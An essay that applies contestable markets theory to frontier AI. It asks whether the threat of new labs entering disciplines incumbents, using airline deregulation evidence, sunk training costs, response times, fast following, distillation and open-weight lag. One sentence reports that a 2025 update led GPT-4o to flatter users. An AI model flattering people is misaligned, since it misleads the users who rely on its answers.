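# Contestable Markets Theory and Competition in Frontier AI

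## How the threat of entry is supposed to discipline a monopolist, and what airlines showed

Contestable markets theory is an economic account of how firms outside a market can hold down the prices of the firms inside it. It bears on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, because only a few companies make them. Creating such a model takes one very large computation, called its training compute, and running it takes more computation for every customer request. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while others keep the parameters private and sell access. If newcomers could easily join the companies at the frontier, having so few of them might do customers little harm, so the question is whether entry is that easy.

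Economists distinguish actual competition, which comes from firms already selling, from potential competition, which comes from firms that could enter. Older theory focused mainly on actual competition. In *Contestable Markets*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Baumol (1982) described the standard view as a rough continuum from unregulated monopoly at the bottom to perfect competition at the top, with performance improving as the number of sellers grows. *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), a book he had just written with John Panzar and Robert Willig, argued that under the right conditions potential competition alone could discipline a monopolist.

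### What makes a market contestable

The argument depends on the difference between fixed and sunk costs. A fixed cost does not change with the amount a firm produces. A sunk cost is the part of a cost that the firm cannot recover by resale or reuse when it leaves the market. An aircraft is mostly a fixed cost and hardly a sunk one, because an airline needs the whole plane whether it carries ten passengers or a hundred, but can bring it to another route or sell it. The airline cannot recover the money it spent advertising the old route, so that cost is sunk. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and average cost is total cost divided by the number of units. Where fixed costs are large, average cost falls as output grows, and one firm may be able to supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could, which economists call a natural monopoly.

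A contestable market is one that a firm can enter on equal terms with the incumbents and leave without losing what it spent to enter, apart from ordinary wear on its equipment. Entry can be expensive, but Baumol required that the entrant have no disadvantage in production technique or in the quality buyers perceive, and that it be able to judge whether entry would be profitable from the prices incumbents charge before it arrives. The condition about prices is a strong one, because it in effect assumes a comfortable response time. Response time is the period in which an entrant can undercut the incumbent before the incumbent changes its price. Critics attacked that assumption and the assumption that entrants have no sunk costs.

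Suppose the conditions hold and a monopolist earns an economic profit, meaning revenue above all its costs, including a normal return on capital. An outsider can enter with the same technique at the same cost, offer the same product at a slightly lower price, and take the monopolist's customers. For a while it earns almost as much as the monopolist did. If the monopolist then cuts its price, the outsider can sell or redeploy its equipment and leave with the profit it has made, a strategy called hit-and-run entry. Even a brief profit will attract an entrant that loses nothing by leaving, so the monopolist can keep the market only by charging a price that yields no economic profit.

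The first result is therefore that firms earn zero economic profit, however few of them there are. The second, that they produce without waste, follows by the same reasoning. If bad management or the wrong mix of inputs raises an incumbent's costs, an efficient entrant could undercut it and still make a profit.

The third result is that once a product has two sellers, its price must equal marginal cost exactly. A price below marginal cost cannot last, since an entrant could copy the incumbent's business, leave out the last few loss-making units, and do better. (Baumol concluded that predatory pricing is impossible in a perfectly contestable market.) A monopolist's price may stay above marginal cost, because an entrant that copied the monopolist and sold a few more units would have to lower the price on everything it sold, which could wipe out the gain. With two incumbents, the entrant can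 undercut one, take all its customers, and also pick up a few from the other, each of whom brings in more than they cost to serve. In this theory, adding a second seller therefore matters a great deal, but adding more after that hardly matters.

Baumol spent a good part of the address on a difficulty with this result. Price equal to marginal cost gives exactly zero profit only where average cost is neither falling nor rising. If every firm's average cost hits its minimum at precisely 1,000 units and customers want 4,030, no division of output among firms gives both marginal-cost pricing and zero profit. Baumol answered that studies of real firms tend to find average cost curves with a flat bottom. If the flat stretch runs from 1,000 units to at least 2,000, any larger output can be split among firms that all produce within it. This solution does not work where average cost keeps falling over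 the whole range of demand.

In a natural monopoly, marginal cost is below average cost, so a firm charging marginal cost would never recover its fixed costs. Zero profit therefore means a price equal to average cost, which is the lowest price at which a monopolist with a single product can stay in business. If the monopolist sells many products, Baumol claimed only a presumption, not a guarantee, that contestability leads to the best available set of prices.

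In a contestable market, costs also determine the number of firms. If a firm produces most cheaply at 10,000 units a year and customers buy 50,000, five firms should emerge, because an entrant could undercut any costlier arrangement. A market with one seller and no history of entry may be one where a single seller is cheapest and does not overcharge. Baumol told antitrust authorities that these features "may be signs of virtue, not of vice", so long as sunk entry costs are negligible.

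### An invented example

Suppose customers buy 65 − 5*p* million units a year at a price of *p* dollars. Each unit costs $1 to make, and any producer must also rent equipment for $100 million a year. A monopolist with no fear of entry maximises its annual profit, which is (*p* − 1)(65 − 5*p*) − 100 in millions of dollars, by charging $7.

| | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
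| Monopolist with no threat of entry | $7 | 30m | $210m | $130m | $80m |
| Monopolist facing costless entry | $3 | 50m | $150m | $150m | $0 |
| Price held at marginal cost | $1 | 60m | $60m | $160m | −$100m |

Now suppose the owner of the equipment rents it by the month to anyone who asks. An outsider rents a set, charges $6.90, takes every customer, and makes about $6.7 million in a month. If the monopolist cuts its price in response, the outsider returns the equipment. Even if the monopolist charged $4 to deter entry, an entrant could undercut it, because that price still yields a profit of $35 million a year. Only at $3, where revenue just covers cost, is there no room for profitable entry. (A price of $11 also yields zero profit, on 10 million units, but an entrant could charge $10 and make money.) Customers gain $160 million a year, measured by the increase in the difference between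 what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, while the monopolist loses $80 million a year.

The market still has only one firm. A second would have to rent its own equipment, which would raise the total cost of supplying the same 50 million units from $150 million to $250 million. The price also stays above the marginal cost of $1, because charging $1 would leave the firm with a loss equal to its entire equipment rent. The threat of entry removes only the monopoly profit, and it does so without another firm entering.

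Baumol said that real markets are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable". He offered perfect contestability as a benchmark, broader than perfect competition because it also applies to industries that are most efficient with few firms.

He also found a case in which free entry does damage. Suppose demand is growing and large plants cost less per unit of capacity than small ones. The incumbent builds enough for today and adds an extension later, because capacity built now for distant demand would sit idle too long. A rival could build a plant the size of the incumbent's first one and sell its output in both periods. At prices low enough to keep that rival out, the first plant's output brings in no more than the plant cost, so revenue from the extra units sold in the second period has to cover the extension. Because the extension is small and therefore expensive per unit, a newcomer can build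 one large plant in the second period, undercut the incumbent and still profit. The newcomer has no better technology, and the incumbent could meet the demand at lower cost by extending its existing plant. Society therefore pays twice for capacity it already had.

### The airline test

Airlines were the obvious place to test the theory. In October 1978 the United States deregulated domestic air travel, and carriers that had needed permission to fly a route could soon enter and leave routes more or less as they liked. *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation* (Bailey and Panzar, 1981) explained why airlines seemed to meet the theory's conditions. Neither author was a neutral observer, because Elizabeth Bailey sat on the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had controlled routes and fares, and Panzar was one of the theory's founders.

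Many routes looked like natural monopolies. On a 1,500-mile flight, an airline that moved from a Boeing 727 to a DC-10 could carry 163 more passengers at a cost of about $52 each, against an average of $81 on the smaller plane, so it made sense to fly a few large aircraft rather than many small ones. In January 1980, only one carrier served 1,161 of the 1,686 nonstop routes that the larger airlines flew, about 69 percent. Yet little of the investment was sunk, because airlines could move their aircraft to other routes and cities had built the runways and terminals. In the year to July 1979, carriers added 449 nonstop services and dropped 332. Entry was harder at crowded airports, where incumbents often held the gates on long leases. Laker Airways could get no space at Kennedy airport, though another airline's terminal there had room, so it issued tickets on Queens Boulevard and bused its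 passengers to the airport.

Bailey and Panzar used a difference in the remaining fare regulation to test whether the threat of entry held fares down. The big national airlines, known as trunk carriers, could charge only slightly more than a standard fare that the Board set by distance. Smaller regional airlines, the local service carriers, could charge up to 130 percent of it. A local carrier that had a route to itself and faced no threat of entry should have charged well above the trunk ceiling. Local monopolists did so on three-quarters of their routes of 201 to 400 miles. But their fares were around the level open to the trunks on 72 percent of their monopoly routes between 401 and 600 miles, and on 85 percent of those beyond 600. A regression by the Board's staff on 43 routes fitted this pattern. On routes under 400 miles, the presence of a trunk rival lowered the local carrier's fare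 by about 16 percent of the standard fare. On longer routes it made almost no difference, as one would expect if the possibility of a trunk rival had already held fares down.

Bailey and Panzar explained the pattern by the aircraft the trunks had available. The trunks had large fleets suited to long routes and could spare a plane for any that became profitable, but few of their planes suited short routes. This explanation is plausible, and the pattern is probably the best evidence for the theory from airlines. But the evidence is thin, because aircraft were scarce that year and the standard fare understated the cost of short flights. The pattern also shows only that something limited fares, not that fares equalled cost. Bailey and Panzar themselves called the evidence "admittedly scanty", and they did not find the same discipline on the trunks' own routes, where fares changed when new airlines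 actually entered.

Later data supported the theory less well. Graham, Kaplan and Sibley (1983), in *Efficiency and Competition in the Airline Industry*, tested the claim that potential competition would keep fares at cost even on highly concentrated routes, where one or two airlines carried most of the traffic. If it did, fares should not have depended on concentration once other influences were allowed for, but in late 1980 and early 1981 they did. Several studies in the following years reached the same conclusion.

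Such comparisons can mislead, however, when a route is cheap to serve for reasons the researcher cannot measure. Fares on that route will be low, and it will probably attract more airlines, so fares and concentration will move together even if the theory is right. Whinston and Collins (1990), in *Entry, Contestability, and Deregulated Airline Markets*, avoided this problem by studying share prices. Incumbents in a contestable market earn no economic profit, so news that a rival is coming should not lower their share prices. The study used 24 announcements in 1984 and 1985 that People Express, a low-fare airline based at Newark, would enter a route. It measured how the share prices of airlines already flying the route moved on the day of the report, and over periods of two and three trading days ending on that day.

 

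The average incumbent lost between $3.7 million and $6.5 million in value. Before tax, that is about what it would have lost by flying its planes on the route empty for three to five months. Incumbents' fares on the entered routes fell by roughly 35 percent, but a year after the announcement the incumbents were offering about 25 percent more seats on average. Whinston and Collins raised the possibility that the incumbents were trying to drive the newcomer out.

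The fall in incumbents' value when People Express entered is evidence against contestability, even if People Express was simply a lower-cost airline whose arrival would have hurt any incumbent. As Whinston and Collins pointed out, the incumbents could lose value only if they had been earning profits before or had sunk costs that kept them on the route at a loss, and a contestable market allows neither.

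*Contestability* (Baumol and Willig, 1986), published four years after the book, reported that regulatory agencies and antitrust decisions in Washington had adopted policies explicitly derived from the theory. Airline mergers peaked in the same years. According to a later survey by Borenstein and Rose, antitrust policy was then fairly lax, and officials gave more credence to the idea that potential competition could discipline prices as effectively as actual competition. Policy tightened towards 1990. Forty-seven new airlines had joined the industry by 1984, but only two of them were still flying when Borenstein and Rose wrote. They attributed some of the renewed concentration to developments nobody had foreseen in 1978. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, where the dominant carrier could offer more flights and destinations than any newcomer, and frequent-flyer programmes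 rewarded passengers for staying with it. An entrant on such a route could have the same aircraft and costs and still sell something passengers valued less, which violates Baumol's condition of equal terms.

The threat of entry did matter, though, and the clearest measurement of it came much later, in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008). Goolsbee and Syverson studied the growth of Southwest Airlines between 1993 and 2004. Southwest often opened at a new airport without immediately flying from there to every other city it served. Its chance of starting to fly a route in a given quarter was about 0.25 percentage points above the near-zero baseline when it operated at one end of the route, and about 18.5 points above when it operated at both. This jump let Goolsbee and Syverson separate the threat from the entry itself on 704 routes.

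When Southwest was operating at both airports on a route but not yet flying between them, incumbents' average fares on the route were 17 percent lower than they had been two to three years before. They were 29 percent lower after it began flying the route, so more than half of the fall came before it entered. Falling airport costs explain little of the early cut, which was still about 15 percent after allowing for the incumbents' fares on other routes from the same airports. It is less clear why incumbents cut fares early. On 223 routes where Southwest announced its service in advance, incumbents had little hope of keeping it out, and fares did not fall significantly before it arrived. This hints that the early cuts elsewhere were meant to deter entry, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out cuts of the same size on both sets of routes.

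This supports Baumol's mechanism, in that a firm outside a market can lower the prices inside it, but it is poor evidence that airline routes were contestable. If they had been, the threat from every other airline with a spare aircraft would already have pushed fares down to cost. Incumbents would then have had little left to cut when Southwest became likely to enter, unless Southwest's own costs were lower. Instead, fares fell when this one airline became likely to enter, and fell again when it did. The effect was also narrow, since incumbents did not cut their fares from Chicago's O'Hare airport when Southwest threatened a route from Midway, across the city.

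## Why sunk costs weaken the threat, and how much of the cost of an AI model is sunk

Even an airline, which can move its planes to other routes, has some sunk costs. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, mentioned advertising and the work of planning complicated routings. These costs may be small, but Stiglitz argued that even a very small sunk cost is enough to overturn the theory's result.

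### How a tiny sunk cost can protect a monopoly

Suppose one firm has a market to itself and a second is considering entering. Both can make the same product at the same cost per unit, but the newcomer must first spend a little money that it cannot recover. If it enters, the firms undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost (Bertrand competition). Neither then earns anything above its production costs, so the newcomer loses what it spent to enter. The newcomer can foresee this, so it stays out, and the incumbent keeps charging the monopoly price. This holds whether the sunk cost is $10 or $10 million, and even if the incumbent paid the same amount when it entered.

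Baumol's entrant decided whether to enter a market based on the prices there before entry. *Are Judges Smarter Than Economists?* (Kleit and Coate, 1991) calls those prices "merely a mirage" once entry involves a sunk cost. The entrant needs to know what the price will be after it enters, and the fiercer it expects competition to be, the less reason it has to enter. Stiglitz even showed that a legal minimum price slightly above cost could lead a second firm to enter, though he did not recommend one.

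The economist Sam Peltzman, who discussed the paper, thought this result held only under very exact assumptions. He expected that if customers faced the monopoly price forever and an outsider could profitably serve them for less, somebody would find a deal that got around the problem. He also knew of no convincing evidence that incumbents commonly keep entrants out in this way. Stiglitz conceded that real entrants may not reason so precisely. If they see some chance that the incumbent will respond mildly, markets with small sunk costs may look much like markets with none. So both the size of the sunk cost and the speed of the incumbent's response probably matter in practice.

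### Response time

Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds argued in a 1983 comment on Baumol's address that hit-and-run entry works only if the incumbent takes longer to change its price than the newcomer takes to set up a business. In *The Nature and Scope of Contestability Theory* (1986), Schwartz argued that even where exit is easy, entry does not pay if incumbents cut prices fast enough, and that the available evidence suggested they do. Stiglitz made the same point about airlines, where fares typically fell very soon after a newcomer arrived.

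Take again the invented market in which customers buy 65 − 5*p* million units a year, each unit costs $1 to make, and equipment rents for $100 million a year. Now add a sunk entry cost of $10 million. The entrant earns roughly the incumbent's yearly profit until the incumbent responds, and nothing afterwards. Entry therefore pays only if

yearly profit × response time in years > sunk cost.

If the incumbent takes six months to respond, it is safe as long as its yearly profit is at most $20 million. Setting (*p* − 1)(65 − 5*p*) − 100 equal to 20 gives a price of about $3.54.

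| Incumbent's response time | Highest price that keeps entrants out | Incumbent's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $3.26 | $10m |
| 6 months | $3.54 | $20m |
| 3 months | $4.17 | $40m |
| 2 months | $5.00 | $60m |
| 1 month | $7.00 (the monopoly price) | $80m |

Without the sunk cost, the price was $3. The entrant would pay the $10 million only once, but an incumbent with a six-month response earns $20 million above its costs every year. Once the response time falls to six weeks or so, the threat of entry does nothing at all. (Stiglitz's own version discounts later profits at the rate of interest, but otherwise has the same form.)

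Martin Weitzman, in another 1983 comment, doubted that a natural monopoly with no sunk costs could exist. If equipment can be rented by the month, a firm could rent it for January only, make a year's supply and store it, paying $8.3 million in rent instead of $100 million for the year. The large fixed cost would disappear, and with it most of the case for having a single producer. A large fixed cost can therefore exist only if a firm has to commit to it for some length of time, which makes it partly sunk. This argument applies only to products that can be stored, which excludes airline seats. *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure* (Amavilah, 2012), a short summary of the early reactions, suggests that the theory may be most useful for perishable goods.

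Baumol, Panzar and Willig replied to their critics that same year. As Stefanadis (1998) recounts in *Sunk Costs, Contestability, and the Latent Contract Market*, they proposed long-term contracts as the answer to sunk costs. Before it spends anything, an entrant signs customers to fixed-price contracts that last as long as its investment will. The incumbent cannot win those customers back by cutting its price later, so the entrant recovers its sunk cost. If the contracts are shorter than the life of the investment, but still long enough, the market is "almost contestable" and the price stays below the monopoly level. In the example, a contract has the same effect as a longer response time. If customers will sign for a year, the highest price the incumbent can safely charge falls from $7 to $3.26.

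Schwartz and Reynolds thought such contracts were infeasible in many industries, because an outsider often cannot sign customers before it enters. Stiglitz added that the cost of finding and signing customers is itself sunk, and that incumbents can use long contracts to tie up customers.

The reply is more convincing where buyers are large. Kleit and Coate modelled a market with five equal sellers, in which a group of buyers with a fifth of the demand can pay an entrant to come in. The sellers do not know exactly how much the entrant would have to sink, but they do not collude to raise prices at all as long as the highest plausible figure is no more than about 30 percent above the lowest. Stefanadis gives the example of Houston Lighting & Power, an American utility that depended on a single railroad and spent $24 million on ten miles of track to reach a competitor's line. After other customers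 did the same, railroads began offering lower rates and better service to customers who might build. Small customers, who could not make that threat, had less success in getting better terms.

### Why research makes it worse

Stiglitz thought the theory fitted worst where technology changes fast. A discovery that cuts costs by $1 a unit saves $1,000 a year for a firm that makes 1,000 units a year and $10,000 for one that makes 10,000, so research favours large firms. Almost all research spending is also sunk, since a firm cannot get back the time its scientists have spent.

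He also described a patent race in which the incumbent runs a few experiments early and promises to match whatever a rival does. The rival can never get ahead, so it never starts, and the incumbent then does the rest of its research at nearly the pace of an unthreatened monopolist. Daniel McFadden, the other discussant, objected that the outcome of real experiments is uncertain, so a small lead does not guarantee victory and a rival may find the gamble worthwhile. His objection seems right for AI, where a lab cannot be sure beforehand which experiments will work.

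Stiglitz found that customers are no better off when a sunk asset soon becomes obsolete, even though the incumbent must then keep reinvesting too. Say a plant costs $120 million, lasts a year, and brings a monopolist $15 million a month above running costs. A rival could build a plant shortly before the old one wears out, endure a brief price war, and then have the market to itself. To prevent this, the incumbent builds its next plant after eight months, when the current one has earned exactly what it cost (ignoring interest). The threat of entry eliminates the monopoly profit by making the incumbent build too often, but customers still pay the monopoly price. AI labs also replace their models early, but their customers do benefit, because the new model is usually better.

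### What an AI lab could recover by leaving

The companies that train AI models, usually called labs, could recover some of their spending more easily than the rest. The compute that runs a model for customers resembles the rented equipment in the example, because a lab can rent it by the hour and stop when the customers leave. Training compute is a sunk cost, even if the lab rents it from the same supplier on the same terms. The lab isn't left with unused machines, but it has paid for the training before its first sale and can't get a refund.

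In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates have typically been too high. If, for illustration, a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That is a large sum to lose, but far less than some economists had feared. Spending on frontier training had been growing about threefold a year when Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, noted that simple extrapolation pointed to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. Kaplan's figures cover only one company, and others may use more computation.

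Korinek and Vipra note that cost estimates usually leave out the trial runs a lab needs to find a design that works, and for a newcomer these could easily cost more than the final run. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Money spent on failed experiments is sunk, because a lab can learn from them but can't sell them.

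The cost of chips that a lab owns is easier to recover, because cloud companies and other labs can use them. But their price falls as better chips arrive, and a lab that leaves because demand for AI has collapsed will find few buyers. Long cloud commitments fall somewhere in between. If the contract allows a lab to sublet the capacity, it loses only the difference between the contract price and the current rental price. If not, it may have to keep paying the full price for years.

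Salaries are sunk once paid, and newcomers often have to pay extra to attract people from the leading labs. But a failed entrant can sometimes recover part of what it spent, because a good team can still be worth something to a buyer. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in a deal that included a $650 million licence, although it is hard to tell how much of that money was for the models and how much for the people.

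That leaves the trained weights, the parameters that training produced. A lab can sell or license them, but no buyer will pay much more than it would cost to train an equally good model, and that cost falls fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, another lab could match a model that cost $140 million to train for about $23 million a year later and $4 million after two years, even without cheaper chips. Open-weight models may lower the resale value further. Falling training costs also make entry cheaper for a lab willing to stay behind the frontier, but a lab that trains at the frontier should probably treat nearly all of its training cost as sunk.

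### How fast an incumbent can respond

A lab can change its public prices by editing a web page, unless a contract fixes them. It can also respond to a rival by releasing a better model. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra found that all four top-ranked labs had released or updated their best model within the previous three months. OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival displaced it from the top of LMSYS, a leaderboard based on users' votes on which of two answers is better.

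Entry takes much longer. With 50,000 of the chips assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ operations lasts about two months, and before that the lab has to find the chips, hire people, collect data and run experiments. xAI, an unusually fast entrant, took 17 months from its founding to reach the top three. Response time counts only from when the entrant begins to sell, but the long delay before then gives incumbents warning, so they can have a lower price or a new model ready.

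If the incumbent took two weeks to respond, an entrant that had sunk $140 million would have to take over a business earning about $3.6 billion a year to break even. If the incumbent took one day, the business would have to earn about $51 billion a year. Contracts signed before entry would not help much either, because a lab can hardly promise what an untrained model will be able to do. Stiglitz remarked that in some research markets it may be virtually impossible to specify the product, its price and its delivery date in advance. A large customer or cloud company could finance the entrant, but entry would then depend on finding such a backer.

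Hit-and-run entry at the frontier therefore looks implausible. Labs have still entered, even though Korinek and Vipra described competition in 2024 as close to Bertrand, with prices that by many accounts barely covered the cost of running the models. In Stiglitz's simplest model, no firm would enter such a market. Labs may have entered partly because their models are not identical. Stiglitz found that entry is easier when products differ, because the price war is milder. Labs also entered because they expect a much larger market later, a reason Korinek and Vipra emphasise. These entrants plan to stay for years and accept losses, unlike Baumol's entrant, who takes a quick profit and leaves.

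### Korinek and Vipra's case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of a model into three types. Pre-training, which creates the general model, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts it to a particular use, adds a smaller fixed cost for each use. Running the model has a low variable cost. Average cost therefore falls as a lab serves more customers (economies of scale). It also falls as the lab adds uses, because the same model can plan a holiday and check computer code (economies of scope).

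As the investment needed for a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than the required investment. Suppose, hypothetically, that customers pay labs a total of $10 billion a year above running costs, and that staying at the frontier costs each lab $1 billion a year. The market can then support ten labs. If the cost triples while the market doubles, it can support six, and if the same changes happen again, it can support four.

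They also expect customers' inertia to favour whoever is ahead. Network effects are weaker than on social media, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. User data can improve a model but is not the main source of better quality, and followers can catch up if extra data soon stops helping much. Their most distinctive argument is that a lab with better internal models can use them to develop the next ones faster, which may extend its lead until nobody can catch it. This holds only if further progress does not become harder too quickly.

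Vipra and Korinek's view of the market changed a good deal in a little over a year. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (September 2023), they wrote that the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly", with more intense competition behind the frontier. They asked antitrust authorities to "ensure the contestability of the market" by acting against strategic behaviour such as predatory pricing. They seem to have meant mainly that incumbents should not be able to shut newcomers out. Baumol's condition is stricter, because it also requires that a newcomer can leave without losing what it spent.

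By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outscored the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead a year before. On LMSYS, the top model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the best model from the fourth-ranked lab. Korinek and Vipra now wrote of "fierce competition" and treated concentration as a risk for the future. They also cited xAI's rise as evidence of how contestable the frontier was for someone willing to spend enough, but most of that spending is sunk, so xAI's rise doesn't show contestability in Baumol's sense. The low prices they described came mainly from labs that were already selling, so they are evidence of actual competition and offer little evidence about potential competition.

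### Is the feedback loop real?

In 2024 Korinek and Vipra had little evidence beyond Google's statement that AI generated over a quarter of its new code. There is better evidence now, but it conflicts. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

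In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed one new model's unusually good result to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Things may have changed within weeks, or the two statements may refer to different things. Either way, the October report is weaker evidence against the loop than it first seemed.

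Even if AI speeds up research, a leader's advantage won't necessarily grow. Suppose a leader is three months ahead. If its research doubles in speed while its rival's does not, a year later it will be ahead by fifteen months of progress at the old speed. If both double, the rival will reach the leader's current position in six weeks instead of three months. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with other labs, so its estimate can't be used to distinguish these cases. Rivals can also use a leader's models in their own research once it releases them, so the leader gains an advantage only from what it keeps to itself, and only for as long as it does so.

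## What new labs, open-weight models and falling prices show

Since 2023 new labs have reached the frontier or come close to it, open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the best ones, and prices have fallen sharply. These are different kinds of evidence about whether the frontier is contestable. Low prices in a market with many sellers show actual competition. Evidence of potential competition would be a lab that had no close rival for some product but still kept its price near cost because it feared entry. The arrival of new labs shows only that outsiders can enter, not that they do so on equal terms or could leave without a loss.

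### Who got in and who gave up

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had raised more than $6 billion by the time it reached the top three, and about $12 billion by the end of 2024. Since February 2026 it has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. DeepSeek, another lab from 2023, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that already owned some 10,000 Nvidia chips. Moonshot started in Beijing the same year, and in early 2024 Alibaba led an investment of more than $1 billion in it.

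Meta had to enter the market a second time after its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new lab, and released a model called Muse Spark in April 2026. By July, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, an updated Muse Spark could compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 could compete with it on coding benchmarks at less than half the price.

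Some younger American labs have also raised billions of dollars. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion within a year of its founding in June 2024, Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, and Reflection AI raised $2 billion that October. None of them had released a frontier model by the end of 2025.

Other labs gave up. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before its founders left for Microsoft. Adept raised $350 million in 2023, and in June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team. Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023, lost its founders to Google in August 2024, and then relied more on other companies' models. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in that deal, many times what investors had put in, so giving up can be profitable. But Google, an incumbent, paid because it wanted the people, and an entrant can't count on such an offer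 when it decides whether to enter. Each deal of this kind also leaves the market with one fewer rival.

Nearly all the successful labs had a billionaire, a rich parent company or a large technology company behind them. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) don't see this as a problem. They point out that Google looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017, when it had just invented the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Big companies invested in both start-ups, but capital usually comes from earlier successes, and those investors don't control the start-ups outright.

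This is good evidence that incumbents can be beaten, but it gives less support to contestability theory, which depends on the threat of entry from firms outside the market. Few firms can risk several billion dollars on entry, and many of those that can, such as Meta, Amazon and Alibaba, already make models. Each time such a firm enters, actual competition grows but fewer potential entrants remain. Money alone may not be enough either. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, remark that Meta and xAI were finding it hard to keep up despite almost unlimited resources.

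### Entering behind the frontier

A lab can avoid much of this expense by fast following, which means matching a leading model's capability some months later. Goldstein and Salib build their case on this strategy. They accept that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that matching it six months later is cheap.

Part of the saving comes from better training methods, which by the estimate they use halve the cost of reaching a given capability every eight months. The rest of their argument rests on a power law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls very slowly as training compute grows:

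loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With this exponent, a lab that uses a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss only about 12 percent higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). To halve its loss, the leader would need about a million times as much compute. A follower can therefore get close to the leader's loss for much less money, although a small difference in loss may matter a lot to a customer with a hard task.

If better methods halve costs every eight months, a follower that waits six months still has to spend about 60 percent of the original cost to train the same model. Goldstein and Salib's main example covers 21 months, though they describe it as a year. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on V3, a better model, in December 2024. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, costs would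 fall about 23-fold in that time, which is close to the reported drop. The $5 million excludes DeepSeek's research costs. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that anyone can now repeat the work for about $5 million.

Followers can also imitate the leaders. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines whether imitation can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Copying published or leaked ideas helps, but leaders can copy too, and a follower still needs months to train a model. Training on the answers of a rival's model, often called distillation, helps followers more. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to pass on much of the reasoning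 skill of DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained this way scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but does not eliminate it.

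Goldstein and Salib conclude that a lab can charge monopoly prices only briefly, and only for what open-weight models can't yet do. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. They also consider training cheap relative to the market. OpenAI earned more than $10 billion of revenue in 2025 on a billion dollars of training and perhaps $5 billion of running costs. This comparison makes the labs look more profitable than they are, because it leaves out research. Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' current losses mostly to investment in research and growth, but a lab that stopped its research would soon fall behind, so research is a regular cost of staying at the frontier.

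### Does user data protect the leader?

Goldstein and Salib think the worry that user data will entrench a leader is out of date. Since late 2024, labs have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This progress depends on the quality of the problems and practice environments, which engineers can build without any users. Too much training on users' preferences can also do harm, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when an update led GPT-4o to flatter people.

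Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that the most valuable business data stays with the customer, whose contract usually forbids the lab from training on it, though they allow that coding may be an exception. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will pull ahead in at least one area, possibly by training directly on user feedback. User data may well matter again, then, though probably for some kinds of work.

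### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model reached the score of the best open-weight one. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

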